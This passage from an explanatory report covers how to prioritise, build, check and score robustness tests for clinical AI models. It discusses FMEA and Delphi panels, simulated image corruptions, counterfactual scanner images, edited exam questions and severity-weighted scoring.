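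Expertise is a poor substitute for measurement when choosing which changes to test, as the uneven effects of Tang's change of camera suggest. *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports another unexpected result. A system that looks for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus correctly identified normal tissue more often when the images were of lower quality. The researchers suspect that it tended to classify unfamiliar blurry images as normal, which could also lead it to miss cancers. A doctor who expected poor images to cause false alarms might have tested for those rather than for missed cancers.

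A small pilot on every shift is therefore useful before the team commits most of its budget. Testing each of the five shifts on 50 photographs would take 250 in total. The photographs for dust should come from healthy patients, and those for the other four shifts should come from patients who have the disease that the AI might miss. A shift that raises the error rate by 30 percentage points would produce about 15 extra errors in 50 photographs, whereas one that raises it by 1 point would probably produce none or one.

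The pilot is too small to prove that a shift is safe. If the AI made no extra errors on the 50 photographs from the replacement camera, the true rate of extra errors could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, the camera's expected harm would be 60, more than the 48 estimated for small pupils. For severe errors, the team should rank shifts by the highest rate consistent with the pilot's results.

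Further testing is most useful for shifts where the result could still change a decision, which may not include the shift with the worst pilot result. If the replacement camera caused 15 extra errors in 50 photographs, the service would already have good reason not to use the AI with it. Most of the 750 photographs remaining from a budget of 1,000 would then be better used to test other shifts.

### Choosing tests that reveal something new

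Xian and colleagues took the idea of priorities from software engineers, who have studied a related problem. In *Prioritizing Test Cases for Regression Testing* (2001), Gregg Rothermel and colleagues looked for ways to order tests so that they reveal faults as early as possible. One simple rule is to run tests in order of how much code they exercise, starting with the most. Another is to choose, at each step, the test that exercises the most code that earlier tests haven't reached.

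FMEA and expected harm both score each shift separately, so they can put several similar tests at the top of the list. For example, small pupils and cataracts both make parts of the retina harder to see. If the AI performs well on one, testing the other may reveal less than testing off-centre photographs, even if those score lower. The comparison with software is limited because clinical teams have no equivalent of counting lines of code. They have to judge which shifts are likely to affect the model in similar ways, and can use the pilot to correct those judgments.

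### When raters disagree

Different raters can produce very different lists of priorities. Ahmed, Bossenberger and colleagues (2021), in *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, had 13 professionals at two American cancer centres score 87 possible failures of the same type of whole-body irradiation machine. The centres' top-20 lists had only six failures in common. Two lists of 20 drawn at random from the 87 would share between four and five on average, so the agreement was barely better than chance.

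Professions also disagreed. At one centre, the average risk priority number (RPN) was 81.6 among medical physicists and 9.6 among radiation therapists. Each profession sees a different part of the work, and the study does not show whose scores were more accurate.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference between the centres mainly to how they operate. For example, one still measured the dose on patients during treatment, while the other had stopped. Such disagreement is useful information, because a clinic that always widens pupils with drops should rank small pupils lower than a clinic that doesn't. Huq and colleagues tell clinics not to adopt their example programme as it stands, and Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against comparing RPNs between sites.

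Two people scoring the same failure can also disagree. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), Bry, Tran and colleagues had two physicists independently score failures of a system that tracks a patient's skin during treatment. For the nine highest-ranked failures, their RPNs differed by up to 66. The largest gap was for choosing the wrong settings template, which had a combined RPN of 127.5. One physicist probably scored it at about 160 and the other at about 95, on opposite sides of the team's cut-off of 100. The team settled such differences by discussion.

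Rangel and colleagues found the most disagreement about detectability, even after discussion. They suggest that differences between scorers affected the action priority table less than the RPN, but some of their results suggest the opposite. When they used the highest score that any physicist gave instead of the average, the number of failures selected rose from 8 to 38 with the table, but only from 24 to 30 under the usual rules.

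Clearer descriptions can reduce disagreement. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives two overlapping items different detectability scores, about 8 for "data corruption" in clinical records and about 3 for "data integrity issues", which it describes as including unnoticed corruption. Their RPNs are 384 and 216. In Rangel and colleagues' study, scores became more consistent after the physicists rewrote vague items as concrete scenarios. A retinal team should therefore rate "photograph taken without eye drops" instead of "poor image quality".

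### The Delphi process and its thresholds

A Delphi process reduces the risk that one confident consultant will sway everyone else, as can happen in an open meeting. Experts give their ratings anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's results and can change their answers. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (2026) traces the method to the US military in the 1950s. It also warns that researchers have no agreed definition of consensus, so a panel should set its threshold before the first round. Otherwise, the organisers could choose a threshold that produces the result they want.

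An agreement threshold means little if the panel is small. *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use* (2026) used a threshold of 70%, but only 11 radiologists took part in the last round. An item needed eight votes to pass, so one changed vote could decide a borderline item.

As of December 2026, no specialty society appears to have published a ranked list of shifts for an AI test suite. The closest precedent comes from a taskforce on robots for thrombectomy, in which a doctor threads instruments through the arteries to remove a clot from the brain. In *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics*, Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026) asked 22 panellists which features test environments, from computer simulations to animal experiments, need to be realistic. All 22 completed three rounds between May and September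 2024. An item passed once 80% agreed. The other items went back to the panel in the next round, along with the level of agreement and any new suggestions.

The panel wanted realistic anatomy, vessels that deform and diseased arteries in every type of test environment, but did not reach consensus on simulated breathing. The percentage excluded people who answered "unsure". This sensibly kept them from voting on matters they didn't know, but it also meant that one clinical measure passed with nine votes out of 11.

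The taskforce's method for choosing features of test environments would be poorly suited to ranking which shifts to test first. So many features passed that requiring all of them from the start could have made early research too expensive. The position statement therefore sorts them into levels. Simple test environments need only realistic anatomy that works with the instruments, standard ones add deformable vessels, and complex ones add blood flow, pulsation and disease. A panel on retinal AI could avoid this extra sorting step by asking each member to divide 100 test photographs among the shifts, because giving more to one shift would leave fewer for the others.

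Experts in a Delphi process can reach agreement and still be wrong. The process is best suited to questions of judgement, such as how bad an unnecessary referral is compared with a missed disease. It can't replace a pilot for estimating how much a change raises the error rate.

### Who should sit on the panel

Physicists took part in 92% of the studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, physicians in 75%, and radiation therapists or dosimetrists, who help plan the dose, in 71%. Eight studies involved only one radiotherapy profession, and it was always physicists. The review does not list patients among the participants.

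A panel drawn from only a few professions is likely to suggest a narrow range of changes to test. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* (2026) included medical physicists and radiation technologists but no doctors or nurses. Its organisers acknowledge that this may have biased the analysis towards technical matters.

Clinicians may also know too little about AI to predict what will make it fail. *AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings* (Gilbert, Gacad and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 reviews and found that low AI literacy and lack of time were common barriers to adoption. This evidence is indirect because the reviews did not test whether clinicians could predict a model's errors. Still, a dermatologist has no particular reason to suspect that a classifier relies on the dark ring at the edge of an image. A developer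 might suspect this but not know how often clinics change their dermatoscopes.

Panel members don't all have to answer every question. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, some doctors and radiation therapists left scores blank when they could not judge a failure. A retinal screening panel could divide the work like this.

| Panel member | Best placed to judge |
|---|---|
| Nurse or technician who takes the photographs | How often each shift occurs, and which faults staff notice |
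| Primary care doctor | What happens after the AI gives a result |
| Eye specialist | How serious a missed disease would be |
| Patients | How much harm a delay, false reassurance or unnecessary referral does |
| IT or equipment manager | Which cameras and software will change soon |
| AI developer or evaluator | Which conditions the training data lacked, and how to run the pilot |

Patients may need questions that don't assume technical knowledge. Robertshaw and colleagues' panel included two patient representatives, but someone from a charity declined to join because the exercise seemed too technical. Asking patients whether they would accept ten unnecessary referrals to prevent one missed disease would help the panel set the harm values, but it would be pointless to ask them to estimate how often software compresses a photograph too much.

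The work also takes time that clinics may not have. Färlin-Helin and colleagues introduced FMEA in a Finnish children's hospital, where staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight. Seven of the others ended for lack of time. Teams of three to six people spent two to four hours on each completed analysis. By contrast, Rangel and colleagues' group met about once a month for roughly three years. Huq and colleagues advise starting with a small project, which for a screening service could mean one AI task and one type of clinic.

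### Asking language models for missing items

Language models can suggest failures that a panel has overlooked. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tried this with the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that automatically plans radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed it twice, listing 68 possible failures the first time and 290 the second. The team then asked for more from ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning-14B and OpenAI's open-weight oss-120B.

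The models produced 190 suggestions. The team rejected 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new ones. Only three had an RPN above 125, the team's threshold for high risk, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. In the highest-ranked failure, staff skip a quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it. Another suggestion, with an RPN of 105, was that the software might work less well for some ethnic groups, a kind of shift that a robustness test could examine. Two groups of users in South Africa considered several risks plausible but said local safeguards made many of them unlikely.

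The models were much worse at ranking. Their average RPN was 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because they gave higher scores for severity and detectability. The concordance between the two rankings was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Newer models might do better, but these results support using language models to lengthen the list and leaving the scoring to people.

The study did not give a second group of experts the same time to look for new failures, so it can't show that the models found anything people would have missed. It does suggest an inexpensive addition to the procedure. A screening service could give a language model its process map, ask it to list possible shifts at each step, and have the people who take the photographs cross out those that never happen.

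## How are realistic test cases made, and how are they checked?

Suppose the retinal screening service decides to test its AI on the replacement camera first. It could borrow the camera and photograph patients, use software to degrade the photographs it already has, or have a generative model redraw those photographs as the new camera might have taken them. A service that uses a chatbot can rewrite patients' messages, which takes very little work apart from checking the results.

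| Source of test cases | Realism | Control over what changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from other sites or devices | High | Low, because patients, equipment and labels change together | High, mostly for collecting and labelling |
| Simulated corruptions | Depends on the corruption and its strength | High | Low to make, moderate to check |
| Images from generative models | Good for some scanners in the training images, untested for others | Fairly high, but the model may change more than intended | High to build, low for each extra image |
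| Rewritten text | Anything from natural to nonsensical | High if only one thing changes | Very low to make, high to check |

### Real images run out quickly

Real data control for differences between patients much better if the same patients appear under both conditions. The screening service could photograph 300 people with both cameras on the same day, and differences between patients would then explain little of any difference in the AI's answers. A radiology department can't easily do this, because a second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation for no medical benefit.

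The usual alternative is to match groups of patients. In their chest X-ray study, Stammel and colleagues discarded images from the unfamiliar scanner until the mix of ages and pneumonia cases matched that of the familiar scanner's images. They started with a public collection of more than 160,000 X-rays and set aside a tenth of the patients for testing. After matching, one of the test sets had 6,179 images, of which only 121 showed pneumonia. If a model detected 80% of those, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The matching also did not account for other differences, such as how ill the patients were.

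### Simulated corruptions

Simulation avoids the shortage because software can apply a corruption to any image that already has a label. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), an early benchmark of this kind, covers 12 datasets and nine types of imaging. Its corruptions come from published descriptions of what goes wrong with each type. For example, it adds stain deposits and air bubbles to pathology images, and the black corners of a dermatoscope's view to skin images. Each corruption has five levels of severity, defined separately for each dataset.

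The average accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, dropped from 75.4% to 56.2% on the corrupted images. Di Salvo and colleagues also report that the task-specific corruptions had the least impact on three of their models. Their scores are weak evidence for this because they divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, under the same corruption. A low score may only mean that AlexNet did especially badly.

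Their training experiment is more useful for designing tests. Training a classifier on the same corruptions used in the test raised its AUROC on corrupted images by 9.2 points. When they left the tested category of corruption out of the training, the gain was 4.0 points, almost the same as the 3.9 from a generic method. More than half of the apparent improvement therefore came from training on the tested category. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* accordingly tells developers who use its benchmark to train only on clean images.

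Benchmark makers disagree about what counts as realistic. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* criticises MedMNIST-C for its low resolution and for giving each type of image its own corruptions. The paper's own benchmark applies the same seven corruptions to every type. As evidence of realism, the paper reports that a model's internal features differ clearly between clean and corrupted images. This shows that the corruptions changed the images, but not that any clinic produces images like them.

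The MedFM-Robust benchmark by Cui and colleagues combines 12 general perturbations with 28 medical ones. The general ones include noise, blur, compression and rotation. The medical ones include streaks from metal implants on CT scans, ghosting on MRI, acoustic shadows on ultrasound, and bubbles in endoscopy. Lists of medical corruptions differ between papers. For endoscopy, *RobustMedSAM* by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulates motion blur, zoom blur and compression, but not bubbles or reflections.

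Cui and colleagues report that 9 of the 15 most damaging perturbations were specific to medicine when two models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, outlined structures in images. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that medical perturbations are especially damaging, because they make up 28 of the 40 perturbations in the benchmark, and 15 drawn at random would include ten or eleven of them on average. The outlining experiments also used only 19 types, so a list of the top 15 leaves out just four.

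The table shows how much MedSAM's accuracy fell on each dataset after full fine-tuning. Accuracy here is the area shared by MedSAM's outline and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover.

| Images | Average fall, general perturbations | Average fall, medical perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Optic disc | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Optic cup | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Brain tumours | 0.022 | 0.011 |
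| Bowel polyps | 0.046 | 0.031 |

Medical perturbations did more damage on skin and eye images, while general ones did more on brain scans and colonoscopy. SAM-Med2D showed the same pattern. When other models answered questions about images, ordinary blur was the most harmful perturbation, lowering accuracy by around eight points, so testers can't assume that medical perturbations matter more than general ones.

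### Equal similarity is not equal harm

A comparison like this is fair only if the perturbations are equally strong. Cui and colleagues try to ensure this with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares an altered image with the original and gives a score of 1 if they are identical. Software adjusts each perturbation until the score falls within one of five bands, from 0.90–0.98 (mildest) to 0.50–0.59 (most severe).

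*Hardware Acceleration in Portable MRIs* (2025) gives the formula, which software applies to small patches of the image and then averages:

SSIM(*x*, *y*) = [(2*μₓμᵧ* + *c*₁)(2*σₓᵧ* + *c*₂)] / [(*μₓ*² + *μᵧ*² + *c*₁)(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*² + *c*₂)]

Here *μ* is a patch's average brightness, *σ*² is how much its brightness varies, *σₓᵧ* is how closely the two patches vary together, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that barely affect the example below.

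If a patch has an average brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, adding 50 to every pixel leaves the pattern intact. Only the brightness terms change, and the score is 2 × 100 × 150 / (100² + 150²) = 0.92. This 50% increase in brightness counts as the mildest level. To reach 0.55 by brightening alone, the average would have to rise to about 334, which is off the scale. Random noise that varies as much as the patch itself gives a score of about 0.67, the second most severe level. A radiologist might still find the noisy image easier to read than the brightened one.

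Like Euclidean distance, SSIM barely changes when a small finding is lost. Painting over a 10-by-10-pixel haemorrhage in a 512-by-512-pixel retinal photograph affects well under 1% of the patches, so the average score stays above 0.99, which indicates a milder change than the benchmark's mildest level.

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, give a similar example for another common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the average error per pixel. They calculated that erasing a stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about the size of a small pea, would change the score for a whole brain scan by roughly 0.03 decibels. Their review of 263 studies found only 18 that recorded both a score of this kind and a reader's assessment on the same data, so researchers have little evidence about how a given similarity score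 relates to a radiologist's judgement. In an experiment in *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025), SSIM stayed fairly stable while brain scans became visibly worse.

A specification could instead define severity by how usable the image still is to radiologists. The two radiologists in *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) rated scans from "diagnostic", which fully supports a diagnosis, to "non-diagnostic", which means the patient needs another scan. For the MRI assistant's motion test, radiologists could view the same scans with increasing amounts of simulated motion and note when they become unusable.

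Readers also disagree, but a tester can sometimes reduce the disagreement by asking them to rank images instead of scoring them. In one study that Mai and colleagues describe, radiologists agreed 70.4% of the time when they ranked images against each other and 25% of the time when they scored them on a scale. Ranking doesn't show whether the better of two images is good enough, so a tester would still need some judgements about whether images are usable.

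Studies with human readers are slow and expensive (*Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms*, 2024), so it would be useful if AI models could check the images instead, but the results so far are discouraging. Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026), in *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, asked 16 openly available models, including versions of MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, to rate medical images from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by an average of 20.6%, but changes in brightness lowered them by only 0.8%. Some of that gap may reflect how strong each corruption was. More seriously, some models rated corrupted mammograms higher than clean ones, by as much as 31%. Ratings of the same clean images also rose by 17% on average when the prompt attributed them to a world-class institution.

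### Redrawing an X-ray as if another scanner had taken it

Simple corruptions imitate faults, but two scanners that are working properly can still produce different-looking images. Stammel and colleagues call their method for simulating these differences counterfactual stress testing, because each new image shows how a real patient's scan might have looked on a different scanner.

The method starts from a causal graph in which the scanner and the patient's recorded sex each affect how the X-ray looks. A generative model learns these effects from images labelled with scanner and sex. To redraw an X-ray, the model first compresses it into numbers that represent what the scanner and sex do not explain, which should include most of the patient's anatomy. The tester then changes the scanner label, and the model generates a new image from the same numbers and the updated labels. The tester can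 also change the recorded sex, or both labels at once.

The table shows how well redrawn images and simple adjustments predicted the real change in performance. The chest X-ray classifiers checked for pneumonia. The mammogram classifiers sorted breasts into four density categories, and were trained on images from one scanner and tested on images from three others.

| Change | Correlation with the real effect, redrawn images | Correlation, best simple adjustment | How often redrawn images gave the right direction |
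|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | About 0.47 | 83% |
| Both, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammogram | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

The simple adjustments had two disadvantages. Stammel and colleagues applied each at one fixed strength, and acknowledge that the right strength is hard to choose. The classifiers had also been trained on images with similar changes in colour and blur, so they were probably resistant to them. But many developers train their models this way, so a hospital testing with these adjustments would face the same problem.

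A correlation of 0.93 makes the method look more precise than it is. Of the 18 chest X-ray results for scanners, nine are on Philips images, where performance fell, and nine are on IDC images, where it rose. Predicting the direction of change for each group is enough to produce a high correlation. The team also reports Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was only 0.49.

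Tau compares all 153 possible pairs of results. In 81 of them, one result is from Philips and the other from IDC. If the redrawn images put all 81 in the right order, as their correct directions imply, then a tau of 0.49 means that they ordered only about 33 of the other 72 pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. The redrawn images were therefore good at predicting whether a scanner would cause trouble, but apparently not which classifier it would affect most. They did better at the latter for recorded sex, where tau was 0.70.

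The weaker result on mammograms also varied across the three scanners. For the Clearview, the redrawn images predicted the change in AUROC with an average error of 0.003, compared with 0.013 for the best simple adjustment. For the Senograph 2000D, whose effect the redrawn images badly underestimated, the average error was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 from a simple adjustment. For the Lorad, most of the simple adjustments came slightly closer than the redrawn images.

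The generative model needs images from the target scanner, but they don't have to come with diagnoses. This helps because labelling images usually takes more expert time than collecting them. But Stammel and colleagues trained on most of a collection of 160,000 X-rays and another of 290,000 mammograms, whereas a hospital might have only a few dozen images from its new scanner.

A generative model that isn't given patients' diagnoses might also alter signs of disease when it redraws an X-ray. Pneumonia was about three times as common in X-rays from one make of scanner as in those from the other (6.1% and 2.0%), so the model might learn faint signs of disease as part of a scanner's typical look, then add or remove them. The change would no longer be label-preserving. Stammel and colleagues list a review by radiologists as future work, and anyone who adopts the method should do that review first.

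### What two clinicians made of 197 edited questions

Text is much easier to alter than an X-ray. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reasoning that language models write out influences their answers. Their software used simple rules to edit medical exam questions. It replaced "mild" with "severe" or "reports" with "does not report", changed the patient's age or sex, or added a sentence such as "The patient drinks three cups of coffee daily."

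In August 2026, the team published a check in which two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions without knowing which models had answered them. Each clinician judged whether the question still made medical sense and whether the original answer was still correct.

| Judgement | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Question valid | 54.8% | 36.5% |
| Question borderline | 39.6% | 36.5% |
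| Question invalid | 5.6% | 26.9% |
| Original answer still correct | 88.3% | 61.9% |
| Original answer ambiguous | 10.2% | 38.1% |
| Correct answer changed | 1.5% | 0% |

On validity, the clinicians' agreement was 0.18 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these percentages, they would agree on 36% of questions by chance. A kappa of 0.18 means they agreed on a little under half.

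Much of the disagreement was about how strict to be. Clinician A rejected 11 questions and clinician B rejected 53, including nine of A's 11. A tester who dropped every question that either clinician rejected would lose 55 of the 197 and could be fairly confident in the rest. Both clinicians were anaesthetists at the same hospital, so specialists in other fields might have rejected a different set.

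Xu and colleagues emphasise that 98.5% of the edits left the original answer defensible, but that figure includes questions one or both clinicians called ambiguous. The two clinicians agreed that the answer was clearly unchanged in only 60.4% of cases. A defensible answer may be enough for a study of reasoning, but in a robustness test, a model would lose marks for choosing another reasonable answer to an ambiguous question.

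The check also shows that testers can be wrong about what an edit does. Most of these edits were supposed to change the clinical evidence, yet the correct answer rarely changed. In one question, the software replaced "acute" with "chronic" before "mountain sickness". The conditions are different, but acetazolamide was still the best of the four drugs listed. A tester who assumed the answer had changed would have marked correct responses as failures.

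It is just as easy to add a detail that is meant to be irrelevant but could matter. One such detail was "The patient's cousin recently travelled abroad." In a question about an unexplained fever, a doctor might want to know more about the cousin. Two clinicians had agreed perfectly on which *types* of edit were meant to change the evidence, but this didn't guarantee that an edit would work as intended in a particular question.

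Narrower questions might have helped the reviewers agree. For *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (2026), a medical physicist and a resident physician judged whether 163 pairs of images matched. They rated the type of imaging, the anatomy and the diagnosis separately, and a fixed rule combined the three ratings. Their kappa was 0.70. Matching images is probably easier than judging an edited question, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But "valid" could mean several things, and reviewers could easily be asked instead whether any sentences contradict each other, whether a real patient could have these findings, and which answer is best.

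Only 14% of questions contained a word that the severity rule could change, and only 10% contained one that the negation rule could change. Xu and colleagues excluded the unchanged questions. Including them would have given the models credit for giving the same answer to the same question.

A language model can produce smoother rewrites than these rules, but checking them still takes a long time. Even at a minute each, the 7,356 physician judgements that Gourabathina and colleagues collected would have taken more than 120 hours.

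### Three kinds of implausible test

An edited question can make medical sense and still be one that nobody would ask. Chang and colleagues sorted the 19 implausible studies in their review into three kinds and wrote rules for borderline cases. The examples in the last column follow those rules.

| Kind | Studies | How to recognise it | A version that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation | 15 | The tester sets out to deceive the model, for example by asking it to justify an answer known to be wrong | A patient misremembers a dose, and a nurse asks the model to check it |
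| Workflow violation | 3 | The input has a form that no clinic uses, such as "[MASK]" in place of a diagnosis | The record says that the diagnosis is "not documented" |
| Attribute mutation | 1 | The tester swaps a basic attribute of the patient, such as sex, for no clinical reason | A later note corrects the sex in the patient's record |

The rules are most useful for repairing tests, because a small change can often turn an artificial case into an ordinary one. They are harder to apply when they depend on intent, because the same false statement about a dose could come from a confused patient or from a tester trying to trick the model. It would be more practical to ask whether someone in the clinic could have written the message.

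A case can pass these rules and still contradict itself. For example, software might change "complains of chest pain" to "does not complain of chest pain" when the next sentence says that the pain began an hour ago. None of the three kinds clearly covers this problem. A plausible case may also be rare. A nurse could plausibly ask about a misremembered dose every day or once a year, and only the clinic's records can show which.

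### Should testers swap a patient's gender?

Chang and colleagues classed only one study as attribute mutation, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, the forerunner of the triage benchmark by Gourabathina and colleagues. One swap in the triage benchmark changes a 66-year-old man who is short of breath the day after a hip replacement into a woman with the same age, history and oxygen level.

The objection to the swap is that it never happens to a patient, so a hospital learns little from it about how a model copes with ordinary variation in its messages. The swap may also change the correct answer. Xu and colleagues class a change of age or sex as one that a model *should* notice, because both can affect a diagnosis. For example, a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman but low for a man.

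Swaps are useful because they isolate the effect of one detail. A hospital's real male and female patients also differ in age, illnesses and the way doctors wrote their notes. If everything else in the text is identical and the model recommends a visit for the man but not the woman, its recommendation depends on sex. Such errors can be dangerous. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a demographic swap led a model to reclassify a patient with signs of sepsis as non-urgent.

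The objection about realism seems to apply to the pair of cases rather than to either case alone. Chang and colleagues illustrate attribute mutation with the instruction "Please swap the gender in the following text." In the triage benchmark, that kind of instruction goes to the model that writes the test cases. The model under test receives only the finished text, which describes a woman who is short of breath after a hip replacement. Hospitals routinely treat such patients.

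The concern about the correct answer is more serious. To address it, Gourabathina and colleagues remove cases that contain listed words such as "pregnancy", "prostate" and "menopause", and repeat their analysis on cases where physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Only 59 of their 100 cancer cases received a gender swap.

A list of words is a crude filter. It includes "ultrasound" and "thyroid", so it can remove cases where sex makes no difference. It can also miss cases where sex is crucial. For example, a doctor will want a pregnancy test for a 19-year-old woman with sudden lower abdominal pain but not for a man with the same symptom, and the case description may contain no word on the list. One of the benchmark's sample cases describes an invasive ductal carcinoma treated by lumpectomy, which is breast cancer, without using the word "breast".

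Gender swaps are worth keeping, provided that a specialist confirms for each case that sex should not affect the decision. A swap can reveal that a model treats men and women differently for no good reason, but the hospital needs real cases from the women who attend its clinic to estimate how accurate the model is for them. Testers should therefore report the results of swaps separately from those of naturalistic tests.

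The recorded-sex images by Stammel and colleagues are instead meant to predict performance in a group of patients, so the redrawn X-ray should include the differences in anatomy that usually go with sex. The researchers warn that it may also include differences in how hospitals took the images, so nobody should read the result as a purely biological effect.

### A checklist for accepting a test case

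Software can do the simple checks on every case, such as confirming that the text changed. Clinicians can then review the cases that remain, ideally before anyone has seen the model's answers. If there are too many to review, they could read 50 of each type first. If a rule were as unreliable as clinician B judged those edits to be, about 13 of the 50 would be bad, enough to justify fixing the rule before making more cases.

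| Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can someone name an event in this clinic that would cause the change? | Keep the case only as a stress test, and label it as one |
| Did the change actually happen? | Remove the case, and don't count it as a pass |
| Is everything else the same as in the original? | Repair it, or list every change |
| Could a real patient, clinician or machine have produced the result? | Rewrite it, for example with "not documented" in place of a mask |
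| Do two clinicians from the specialty independently give the same correct answer? | Remove the case, or accept every answer they consider reasonable |
| Is the finding still visible to a specialist? | Change the correct response to declining or asking for another image |
| Did readers, and not only a similarity score, judge the severity? | Have readers rate a sample at each level |
| If age or sex changed, does a specialist agree that it should not matter? | Remove the case, or write a new correct answer |
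| For generated images, do the results match those on at least some real images from the same device? | Don't use them to predict performance |
| Did the developer train the model without this corruption or these images? | Use a different corruption or new images |

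## How should the results be scored, and what counts as a pass?

After running every original and altered case through a model, a team can summarise the right and wrong answers in several ways, and the choice can affect which model scores best. In the table, *A*₀ is accuracy on the original cases, *A*₁ is accuracy on the altered ones, and *n* is the number of cases. A specification can replace accuracy with whichever measure suits the task.

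| Measure | Formula | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | *A*₀ − *A*₁ | A model that was poor to begin with |
| Relative drop | (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀ | A sharp rise in errors when accuracy starts high |
| Flip rate | Number of answers that change / *n* | Whether the new answers are better or worse |
| Worst-group performance | Lowest accuracy in any group | How common that group is, and the effect of chance |
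| Severity-weighted score | Σ(*wₖ* × *Eₖ*) / *n* | The value judgements behind the weights |

In the last formula, *Eₖ* is the number of errors of one type, such as missed disease, and *wₖ* is how much each counts.

A relative drop in accuracy can make a serious problem look small. If accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, the relative drop is about 2%, but the number of errors has doubled.

Worst-group performance can make a sound model look bad. Suppose a model is truly 90% accurate in each of ten patient groups, and the test has 20 cases from each. By chance alone, the lowest group will score 80% or less about three times in four. Scoring a model on its worst result across several versions of a case has a similar problem, because each added version gives the model another chance to fail. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of versions.

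### Models that look stable for the wrong reason

A program that outputs "no referral needed" for every screening patient has a flip rate of zero, and its accuracy never drops when the camera changes. If one patient in ten has disease, the program is 90% accurate but misses every patient who has it.

Real models can come close to this. In the study of written reasoning by Xu and colleagues, BioMistral-7B changed its answer after only about 1% of the edits meant to disturb it. Its score for hazardous changes, 0.06, was the lowest and so apparently the safest, but it answered only 38% of the original questions correctly. Gemma-2-9B had a slightly worse hazard score, 0.08, but answered 67% correctly.

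Comparing a model's results in two conditions doesn't always show why it failed. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) compared models' answers to a patient with their answers to a doctor asking about much the same case. Llama 4 did badly in both conditions, so the gap between them could not show whether it was withholding information from patients or lacked it.

Testers should therefore report accuracy on the altered cases as well as any drop, and include cases in which the answer ought to change. They can also compare the model with a trivial rule, such as recommending nothing, as *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) does. Its benchmark contains 100 requests for specialist advice, each with ten variants that specialists judged should not change the advice. In results from 2026, recommending nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the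 AI systems. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, so counting only bad advice would have missed them.

### How much worse is a missed disease than a false alarm?

Xu and colleagues' hazard score weights each changed answer. Their software classes an answer as serious if it contains any of 18 terms, such as "sepsis" or "stroke".

| Change in the model's answer | Weight |
|---|---|
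| Serious to benign (a missed serious condition) | 1.0 |
| Benign to serious (a false alarm) | 0.3 |
| Benign to a different benign answer | 0.5 |

The list of terms includes "cancer" and "carcinoma" but not "melanoma", and it would class "antiseptic" as serious because the word contains "septic". The weights also don't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that drops a mistaken diagnosis of sepsis receives the full penalty. When two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, they agreed that ten were harmful, but the keyword score flagged only two of the 75. It missed harmful changes of treatment when none of the options named a serious diagnosis.

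Xu and colleagues found that other sets of weights left the ranking of models unchanged. This is weaker support than it seems, because if the terms rarely match, nearly every change gets a weight of 0.5 and the score is roughly half the flip rate, whatever the other two weights are.

Screening and emergency care need different scoring weights. Suppose a hospital gave missed serious conditions a weight of 1.0 and false alarms a weight of 0.3. If *p* is the chance that a patient has the condition, raising the alarm is worthwhile when *p* × 1.0 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 0.3, or when *p* is above about 23%. An emergency department that followed this rule would send home a patient with a 20% chance of a heart attack. To justify raising the alarm at a 2% chance, a missed case would have to count 49 times as much as a false alarm.

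A lower ratio is easier to defend in screening, where the next round may catch a slow-growing disease and false alarms affect many healthy people. Even there, a 23% threshold is probably too high. The invented retinal weights used earlier to rank shifts, 20 for missed disease and 1 for an unnecessary referral, imply a threshold of about 5%.

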